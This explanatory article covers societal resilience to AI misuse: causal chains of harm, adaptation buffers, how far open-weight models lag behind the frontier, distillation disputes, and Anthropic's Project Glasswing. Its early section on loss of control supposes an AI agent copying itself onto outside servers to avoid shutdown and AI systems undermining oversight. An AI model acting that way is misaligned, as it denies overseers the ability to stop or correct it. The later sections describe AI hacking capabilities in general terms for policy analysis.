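# How societal resilience to AI-enabled catastrophic misuse changes as capabilities grow

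## From a new AI capability to a harm: the basic concepts

Societal resilience to AI-enabled catastrophic misuse is a society's capacity to absorb, recover from and adapt to very large harms that people deliberately cause using artificial intelligence. The subject draws on AI safety research and older fields such as computer security, public health and disaster planning. Resilience changes as AI systems become more capable, because greater capability changes what attackers and defenders can do and how much damage follows if a system escapes its operators' control.

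Misuse means using an AI system to cause harm on purpose. It is catastrophic when it causes mass deaths or the collapse of services that a whole country depends on. A clear example would be a terrorist group using an AI system to break into the software that runs a national electricity grid, then keeping the power off until hospitals failed.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, restrain or stop an AI system. For example, an AI agent (a system that acts on a computer by itself, rather than only answering questions) might copy itself onto outside servers and keep running after its operator tries to shut it down. Loss of control usually differs from misuse in that nobody has to intend harm. But the two can overlap, because people could also cause a loss of control by deliberately releasing a highly autonomous system, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI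 Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out.

Definitions of "loss of control" differ in how severe the situation must be. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies the term as soon as developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) instead describes three levels of severity. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. Resilience matters most for bounded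 loss of control, because a deviation puts little strain on a society and no society can recover from strict loss of control.

### The causal chain

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from a new AI capability to damage into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Its running example is spear phishing, which means sending deceptive messages tailored to a particular recipient.

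The first stage is development, in which a company trains a general-purpose language model that can, among many other things, write persuasive personal emails. During diffusion, other people get access to that ability through a chatbot, a paid interface for programmers, or an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In the use stage, a criminal has the model write thousands of emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, each mentioning the recipient's job and colleagues. The initial harm occurs when one employee types a password into a fake login page and the criminal gets into the company's files. The impact is what follows from the break-in. The criminal sells weapon designs to a foreign government, which copies the weapon or learns its weak points, and people die as a result.

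The difference between the last two steps is easy to overlook. Bernardi and colleagues define an initial harm as roughly an event that would, by default, leave someone worse off or violate someone's rights. The phrase "by default" allows for the possibility that someone intervenes. If the company notices the theft in time, the stolen designs may never hurt anyone.

People can intervene just before each step. Two kinds of intervention, which Bernardi and colleagues call capability-modifying, change the capability itself or its spread. The other three kinds are forms of adaptation.

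| Intervention | Step it comes before | In the phishing case |
|---|---|---|
| Development intervention | Development | The company trains the model to refuse requests for phishing emails and to resist tricks that get round its refusals |
| Diffusion intervention | Diffusion | The company releases the model in stages, keeps it behind its own interface and closes the accounts of customers who break its rules |
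| Avoidance | Use | Firms make staff names and contact details harder to find; states prosecute phishing |
| Defence | Initial harm | Firms train staff, flag suspicious emails and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files |
| Remedy | Impact | The manufacturer keeps false designs among the real ones; the government gives engineers reasons not to work for the foreign buyer |

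Prosecution may look misplaced there, since it happens after the crime. It belongs under avoidance because the prospect of punishment deters people from trying.

Adaptation, on this account, lowers the expected harm without changing which capabilities exist or how far they have spread. Bernardi and colleagues compare it to the part of climate policy that deals with living in a warmer world rather than cutting emissions. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by one of the same authors, draws a parallel with cars, noting that road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seatbelts, crumple zones, speed limits, safety campaigns and changing attitudes to drink-driving all helped.

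Bernardi and colleagues argue that preventing misuse by controlling AI models gets harder every year. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing. Two years later, Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, more developers can train such models, and some will release them without safeguards. Small teams can also cheaply remove the safeguards from a model if they have its parameters, which can leak. The parameters of Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after the company began sharing them with researchers. Restrictions also block good uses, since a virology student and a would-be bioterrorist may ask similar questions.

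Diffusion interventions are still useful because they lengthen the adaptation buffer, the time between when someone foresees or first builds a dangerous capability and when it becomes widely available. But a society may not use that time to adapt. Governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Bengio and colleagues also found little concrete research on whether most protective measures are effective against AI-related harms. The measures in the table are examples, and nobody has ranked them by merit.

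The same chain fits loss of control, except that the third step may have no "user". Bernardi and colleagues imagine companies, governments and armies handing decisions to AI systems because the systems seem cheaper or better on average. The initial harm is that AI makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale without effective human oversight. The impact could be a few terrible decisions, or people being unable to take the power back. Avoidance would mean legally limiting automation, defence would mean requiring human approval for important decisions, and remedy would mean removing the AI system from that role. Bengio and colleagues call this gradual route passive loss of control, and distinguish it from active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines oversight.

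### Resilience, vulnerability, threat models and risk profiles

Writers on AI use "resilience" in two senses. Bernardi and colleagues use it narrowly, to mean the capacity to adapt. For them, a resilient society can repeatedly identify the risks that new AI systems bring, work out possible responses, put some of them in place and measure the results. The ISO vocabulary of risk management, which India adopted unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), similarly defines resilience as an organisation's "adaptive capacity".

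Disaster planners define resilience more broadly. *Resilience* (2017), a glossary entry from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), also includes resisting a hazard, absorbing it and recovering from it. Bengio and colleagues follow this wider usage. In a cyberattack, for example, a firm resists by requiring a second proof of identity at login. It absorbs the attack by disconnecting infected machines while backup systems keep running, and recovers by rebuilding from copies it kept offline. Other firms adapt afterwards by changing their practices in response to incident reports.

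The wider sense includes coping capacity, which *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) defines as the resources that let a society respond and recover immediately after a shock. The paper distinguishes this from adaptive capacity, which works over years, and notes a tension between the two, since coping tends to preserve the existing system while adapting may mean replacing it. For example, a hospital that restores its old network within a day of an attack has coped very well, but it has also brought back the flaw that let the attackers in.

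For catastrophes, it is more useful to define resilience in the wider sense, as the capacity to absorb a harm, recover from it and adapt to the next one, because a society has to get through a catastrophe before it can learn from it. Resilience also matters for loss of control, where researchers have concentrated almost entirely on prevention, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). That paper also includes resilience to the countermeasures themselves. Containing a runaway AI system might require an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, which would be very hard for a country that cannot manage without that infrastructure for a few days.

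Vulnerability refers to the conditions that make a society likely to be harmed by a given threat, in line with UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017). Heavy dependence on digital services is an example for cyberattacks, and poor population health is one for disease. Gandhi and colleagues build indicators of vulnerability alongside indicators of coping and adaptive capacity, and concede that the categories overlap. (Computer security specialists use the same word for a weakness in a piece of software. "Flaw" is clearer for that.)

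A threat model describes, step by step, one causal path from an AI capability to a harm. The story of the arms manufacturer is a simple example. A risk profile is the whole set of threats that a system or a society faces at one time, with their estimated likelihood and severity. A bank might list phishing as frequent and mild, and an attack through an unknown software flaw as rare and severe. If AI makes such flaws easy to find, the second kind of attack can become more likely even if the bank changes nothing.

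### Putting numbers on the chain

Risk analysts often reduce a threat model to a product of three terms:

expected harm = attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AI and splits the first term into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes in a year. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 criminals each run 50 phishing campaigns a year, that 1% of campaigns succeed, and that each success costs the victim $100,000. That makes 10,000 attempts, 100 successes and $10 million of expected harm a year. If AI doubles each of the four numbers, expected harm rises sixteenfold to $160 million because the factors multiply, even though none of the new figures looks alarming by itself.

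Each of the three kinds of adaptation reduces a different term. Avoidance reduces attempts, defence reduces the chance of success, and remedy reduces the damage. In the invented case, defence alone would have to cut the success rate from 2% to 0.125% to bring the total back to $10 million. If the reduction were spread over all three terms, each would have to fall by much less.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the terms for nine kinds of cyberattack, comparing attackers who make little or no use of AI with attackers who have the AI of October 2025. Expected harm rose in seven of the nine, most of all in phishing by amateurs, and no single factor drove the increase in every case. These results are tentative because human experts supplied estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against smaller firms, and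 language models playing the part of experts supplied the rest. Where both gave estimates, the humans expected much larger increases, sometimes more than ten times larger. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and AI systems have improved a great deal since the study.

The formula has weaknesses that matter particularly for catastrophes. It gives an average, and much of that average can come from a very rare, very large disaster, which is what experts find hardest to estimate. It also works poorly for attacks that nobody yet attempts, because the starting number of attempts is zero, and multiplying zero by any amount of AI assistance still gives zero.

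### How growing capability acts

With the chain and the formula in hand, the effects of more capable AI are fairly easy to list.

- More people can attack. Bernardi and colleagues worry in particular about small terrorist groups, which have less reason than states to fear retaliation.
- Each attacker can try more often, because software can write emails or probe networks around the clock. This has limits: in the estimates of Murray and colleagues it was never the largest contributor, since attackers still need infrastructure and still risk detection by the police.
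- The worst outcome gets worse. A system that can only write emails threatens passwords, whereas one that can find and exploit flaws in industrial software may threaten a power grid.
- Attacks outrun human response. If an AI system gets from finding a flaw to exploiting it within hours, a defence that waits for someone to read an alert comes too late, which raises both the chance of success and the damage.
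- Society gives AI systems more access. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to push AI into high-stakes settings, and argue that this leads towards a "state of vulnerability", in which a single malfunction could cause loss of control.
- Old threat models stop fitting, because they assume the skills, pace and budget of human attackers. Murray and colleagues expect to have to revise and replace their own models constantly, and acknowledge that their method cannot capture wholly new kinds of attack.
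- Defenders gain the same tools. Google's AI agent Big Sleep, which looks for unknown software flaws, foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025, though a similar agent in other hands would find flaws to attack.

Whether expected harm rises or falls depends a good deal on whether attackers or defenders use the tools first. Murray and colleagues left defenders' responses out of their models because they thought attackers were likely to adopt AI faster. But Bernardi and colleagues argue that widely available AI may lag behind frontier models, the most capable at a given time, so defenders with early access to them could find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good.

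## The adaptation buffer: how long defenders have before a capability spreads

Early access to a capability helps defenders only until attackers get it too. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner argues that governments should plan around this period, the adaptation buffer. She thinks society should assume that the capability will spread and use the time before it does. Toner disagrees with people who want to keep dangerous models away from malicious users indefinitely, and she accepts their critics' view that such controls would fail in the long run. But she also faults those critics, who consider the controls draconian, because they tend to reject them without proposing another way to reduce the danger.

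### Why a dangerous capability gets cheaper

Capabilities are expected to spread mainly because their cost falls. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of developers learning to get more out of each unit of computing. Training a model to a given level costs less, which the paper calls the access effect, and a given budget buys a better model, which it calls the performance effect. A developer with a very large budget therefore reaches a new capability first, and one with a moderate budget reaches it later, when the richer developer already has a better model.

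If the cost of a capability starts at *C* and falls by a constant factor *f* each year, it comes within a budget of *B* after log(*C*/*B*) ÷ log *f* years. At the rate Mosaic claimed for GPT-3, someone with $1 million could train a model that had cost $100 million four years earlier.

Most attackers will not have to wait that long, because they don't need to train anything. Once one developer publishes a model's parameters, everyone else pays only to run it. Running it soon becomes cheap too. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less (*Open-weight models*). So when a capability becomes widely available depends less on attackers' budgets than on when a well-funded developer publishes a model that has it.

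Toner distinguishes between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. A policy with a frontier target concerns whichever systems are most advanced at the time. Even as the frontier advances, those systems continue to need enormous computing clusters, which are expensive and fairly easy to find. A policy with a fixed-capability target concerns a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid. That ability gets cheaper every year, so a government trying to restrict it must watch more and more people with less and less success. Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium each year, until anyone with a large plot of land comes under suspicion because soil naturally contains traces of uranium.

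Terrorist misuse is a fixed-capability problem, because a terrorist who wants to shut down a grid needs only a model that is good enough for the task, even if better models exist.

Developers and governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying when a capability becomes widely available, for example by keeping frontier models private for some months. Researchers can lengthen it by forecasting a specific capability earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. Toner thought the buffer had already begun in biology. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and she considered that forecast clear enough to start preparing.

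### Will the defences be ready?

The buffer is long enough if the following holds:

decision delay + building time ≤ warning + lag

The decision delay runs from when someone foresees the capability to when somebody with the authority and money decides to act. Building time runs from that decision until the defences are in place. The warning is the time between the forecast and the first model with the capability, and the lag is the time from that model until the capability is widely available. The warning and the lag together make up the adaptation buffer, which is the time defenders have to decide and build.

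Here is an example with invented figures. In January, testers predict that the next generation of models will be able to take over the control systems of water plants. The first such model arrives in April, and an open-weight equivalent follows six months later, in October. Counting from the January prediction, the government takes four months to order water companies to disconnect those systems from the internet, and the companies take another twelve months to do it. They finish in May of the following year, seven months after anyone could download a model capable of the attack.

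| Change (all figures invented) | Months needed | Months available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 16 | 9 | 7 months late |
| The government decides in 1 month instead of 4 | 13 | 9 | 4 months late |
| The companies need 8 months instead of 12 | 12 | 9 | 3 months late |
| Testers foresee the capability 8 months ahead instead of 3 | 16 | 14 | 2 months late |
| Developers hold back open weights for 3 more months | 16 | 12 | 4 months late |
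| All four changes | 9 | 17 | 8 months early |

An extra month helps defenders equally wherever it comes from, so it makes sense to look for the months that are easiest to gain. Time spent deciding is a good candidate, because nobody builds anything during it. A government could save three months without any new technology by agreeing in advance what test result would trigger the order to the water companies.

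In real cases, the warning time can be negative, because people may discover a capability only after a model that has it is already in use. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, worry that discovery may come even later, after open release and misuse, when no buffer remains. The lag can also vanish if thieves steal a model's parameters or, as Toner points out, if someone invents a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Defences also rarely arrive all at once. If most of the water companies finish early, that helps less than it seems to, because attackers can pick the ones that haven't.

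### How a backlog forms

The inequality covers one threat at a time. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a new threat appears every four months, each with a nine-month buffer, and that one team of defenders needs six months to deal with each. The team could deal with any one of these threats in time, but it can't start on the second until it has finished the first. Measured from when each threat appears, the first defence is ready after six months, the second after eight, and the third after ten, which is too late. The tenth is ready after two years.

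A longer buffer only delays the point at which defenders fall behind. If all the buffers grew from nine months to fifteen, the team would handle the first five threats in time instead of the first two, and then fall behind. To stop the backlog growing, defenders have to deal with threats at least as fast as new ones appear, either by hiring more teams or by building defences that work against several threats at once. Toner's suggestions include some defences of the second kind, such as antiviral drugs that work against many viruses and security products designed to improve whenever the AI models inside them do.

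### How far behind open-weight models are

The lag is the only one of the four terms that anyone measures regularly. The usual method is to take the best open-weight model, find the past frontier model it matches, and count the time between the two. Groups differ on what counts as a match.

Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into a single index. For each day of the period it studies, it takes the best open-weight model so far and finds the most recent date when the frontier was not significantly better. The test is generous, because Epoch AI resamples the benchmark scores many times and counts the open model as caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples.

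CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compares the abilities of Chinese and American models over time using a method from school exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and gives each task a difficulty δ. The chance that a model solves a task is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty and about 73% when ability is one unit higher. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the results.

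Some groups measure hacking specifically. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short tasks and on longer attacks against simulated company networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) uses a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only cyber skills. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data on the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long the tasks would take a person. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

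| Published | Measured by | What they measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking, by GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
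| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking, by GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro; Amazon Ergo | 93 days; 177 days |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they use different rules for when an open model has caught up. Epoch AI's estimate of four months would become six if it required the open model's score to be strictly higher. The choice of test matters more. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek itself reported, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, some of which are secret, it matched one released eight months earlier. Epoch AI also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. It adds that developers of closed models don't always release their best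 ones. Both points suggest the true lag is longer than four months. AISI's figures may slightly overstate the lag, because AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models.

The lag has probably fallen a good deal since 2024, when an Epoch AI estimate cited by Özcan and colleagues put it at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Evidence from the past year conflicts on whether it is still shrinking. AISI found a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking for open models released between January and September 2025, and a narrower one in 2026, while Epoch AI's general figure rose from three months to four. Mozilla found that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed ones, which would eventually close the gap if these rates continued. But Mozilla also observes that the gap resets with every round of releases, so it will look smaller just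 after a big open release than just before. A fair reading of the table is a lag of three to eight months, with no clear trend.

An average can also hide a large gap in the skill that matters most. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest advances in hacking that UK AISI had recorded. Three months later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had caught up. Kimi K3 was given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, and it never used one to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. But in one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.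 The simulated network had no active defenders, and some real networks have almost none.

The models that arrive at the end of the lag are also more convenient for an attacker than the originals were. When DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI asked again a few times. A full attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models AISI used for comparison, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not get as far.

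Developers can still lengthen the lag. Anthropic did so in Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Makers of open-weight models can do it too. The Chinese company Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's parameters while it finished safety work, Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

### Distillation

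Distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs, may be one reason the lag is so short. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and adds the answers to its own model's training data. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, explained that this is often ordinary practice. Google distils its large Gemini models into smaller and cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model against its terms of use. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used over 24,000 accounts to distil its models through more than 16 million exchanges.

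On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the accusation official in a joint cybersecurity advisory. The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to the agencies, the companies got round regional restrictions through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations", and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked them. Moonshot AI allegedly took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

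China rejected the US claims. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed the country's AI to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" and urged Washington to stop making unfounded accusations. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and pointed out that some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It also promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

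The two governments are partly arguing about different things. In their advisory, the American agencies concede that distillation is a legitimate technique but object to its scale and to the evasion of controls. The commerce ministry defended the technique and did not address the accounts and intermediaries.

For the adaptation buffer, how much time distillation saves matters more than whether it is fair. The agencies call it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". They infer this from the size and sophistication of the campaigns, which shows that the companies valued distillation but not how far behind they would be without it. The agencies also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. Toner testified in April that there was strong evidence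 of distillation but that it was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up. She pointed out that it can't copy a whole model. It lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of training, and Chinese engineers also do original work.

If distillation matters, the lag depends partly on what frontier developers sell. Nobody can distil a model that its developer keeps private, so withholding a model would delay imitators as well as misuse. Blocking distillation is harder once a model is on public sale. The agencies recommend looking for suspicious accounts, sharing information between companies and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Toner warned that attempts to restrict distillation are likely to affect some legitimate customers too.

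The United States has also considered sanctions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that they would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation, though Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggests that the administration wants to preserve open AI development. Sanctions might slow particular companies, but Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) found Chinese organisations using increasingly sophisticated ways to train on the outputs of American models, which could also weaken American limits on chip sales.

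### Nonproliferation, resilience and the frontier as a shield

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for nonproliferation. They want governments to track advanced chips, developers to guard the parameters of dangerous models, and models to have safeguards that make them less useful for attacks. Toner accepts most of their reasoning. She agrees that AI may make it much easier to attack infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that some people will try, that society can't reliably stop them, and that a single success could kill thousands or even millions. She objects that the proposed controls target a fixed level of capability. Chip controls can limit who builds a cluster of several hundred thousand chips, but they can't stop someone with eight chips in a basement.

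A supporter of nonproliferation could object that a buffer doesn't help if the defences are late, since seven months is enough time to start a pandemic. That is true, and Toner doesn't claim that adaptation will always succeed. But controls that fail after a few years only postpone the same problem, and a society that had relied on them would have built no defences in the meantime.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Toner reports that many advocates of nonproliferation, when she presses them, say they want a delay of a year or two so that defenders can prepare, which is roughly her own position. Özcan and colleagues also take a middle position. They would let developers release a model's parameters only if they have credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks, while governments invest in preparing society.

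In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put resilience first for a different reason. They argue that AI will change society over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. They think nonproliferation is hard to enforce and would concentrate AI in a few companies, whose failures would then affect everyone. They prefer defences that work whatever model an attacker uses, such as email filters that catch phishing.

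Toner would agree with much of that, but slow adoption does not clearly help defenders. Hospitals, water companies and government departments tend to adopt things slowly. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about them, they will take a long time to build defences, while a small criminal group can download a new model the day it appears. The same disagreement came up in August 2026, when Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, argued that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Delangue is right about software that updates itself across millions of machines. Papadatos seems right about most other cases, though attackers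 are also slowed by the need for infrastructure and the risk of arrest.

Even when defenders have a better model than attackers, they need time to deploy the remedies it finds. Some argue that the lag takes care of itself because defenders with a frontier model can always beat attackers with an older one. If GPT-6 can find every flaw that GPT-5 can exploit, it hardly matters who has GPT-5. Toner thinks this works to some extent in some cases, and counts it as one way to use the buffer. But in October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had already repaired those flaws, but the repairs couldn't protect users who didn't have them yet. The delay is much longer for vaccines, which have to be tested, manufactured and distributed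 after an AI system has helped to design them.

### What the buffer cannot do

Toner is not confident that her strategy would work if AI progressed so fast that several new kinds of misuse arrived within a few years, alongside economic disruption, international conflict and perhaps AI systems that nobody can control. Forecasts would give less warning, and new threats would arrive more often, so a backlog could form even if defenders handled each one quickly. AI might speed up the defenders' work too, but it can do less to shorten the months that regulators spend consulting or factories spend installing equipment.

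She also excludes AI takeover from the argument. People have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools in the wrong hands, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. The lag protects society from misuse because the danger comes from people who don't have the model yet. An AI system that escapes control could do harm from inside the company that built it, before anyone else has a copy, so the lag gives defenders no extra time. They would have only the warning before the first dangerous model, which is one reason some people propose slowing frontier development itself.

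## Software flaws found by AI: Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to deliberately create an adaptation buffer. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company gave it to organisations that maintain important software to let them repair their code first. People have repaired the flaws much more slowly than the model found them.

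### The path from a flaw to an installed fix

Finding a flaw is the first of five steps.

1. Discovery: a researcher or an AI model notices that a program misbehaves, for example by crashing when it opens a malformed file.
2. Confirmation: someone reproduces the problem and judges whether an attacker could use it and how much damage that would do. Security specialists call this triage.
3. Disclosure: the finder privately tells the maintainers, the people who look after the program's code.
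4. Repair: the maintainers write, test and publish a corrected version, known as a patch.
5. Installation: the people who run the program replace the old version.

An attacker can strike at any time until the last step is complete. Before the patch comes out, the attacker has to find the flaw independently. A flaw that the developers don't yet know about is called a zero day. Once the patch is out, it gives attackers clues to where the flaw is, so anyone who hasn't installed it is in more danger than before. An open-weight model exploited this gap between release and installation when it turned Firefox's published fixes into working attacks.

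Finders therefore withhold the details, usually until 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. A deadline pressures maintainers who might otherwise ignore a report, but finders sometimes end up publishing a flaw that nobody has repaired.

### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to go from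 ordinary user access to complete control of a machine. Maintainers had patched the OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws before Anthropic described them.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) confirmed that Mythos Preview was more capable at hacking than earlier models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could do before April 2025. AISI also gave it a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, like the 20-hour one that Kimi K3 later completed once. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It could not finish a second simulation involving industrial equipment. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new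 AISI tests* that a month later a newer version finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three.

These simulations had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks, but left open whether it could do the same to well-defended ones.

AISI has also had trouble keeping its forecasts up to date. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then went well beyond the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026). It was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

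### Who got the head start, and how long it lasted

Anthropic's launch partners were Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the Linux Foundation, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and the bank JPMorganChase. Over 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. In June it added about 150 more organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Starting with companies like these makes sense because a repair to Windows or Linux protects everyone who installs it.

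Anthropic explained its caution in a progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). It judged that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, and it expected many developers to have similar models soon.

The head start has no single end date, because rivals caught up with different abilities at different times. AISI's results put GPT-5.5 in the same class as Mythos Preview within about five weeks of the launch, though GPT-5.5's developer could still refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. Attackers have more freedom with open-weight models, and Kimi K3's mixed results in July suggest the lead over those models was about three months for attacking a simple network and longer for the hardest kind of exploitation.

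Anthropic held Mythos Preview back for longer. The model was still unreleased on 29 July, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026). In October, six months after the launch, Anthropic opened an expanded scheme that lets security professionals who pass its checks use its most capable models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, with fewer restrictions.

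Some experts doubt that there was much of a head start in finding flaws. The Schneier on Security blog post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) calls the idea that Mythos finds flaws better than other models "just not true". Anthropic concedes that many generally available models can find large numbers of flaws, but says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find. Mozilla's experience suggests that Mythos is also better at finding flaws. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. That wasn't a controlled comparison, since Mozilla was examining a different version and may have put in more effort.

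### Found, confirmed and repaired

By 22 May, Anthropic's partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Few details are public, because publishing them early would help attackers. More is known about the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned itself. The Decoder (2026) recorded the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) publishes current figures on a dashboard.

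| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The reported flaws include some that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers without a check by an outside firm (1,129 in May and 3,225 in November).

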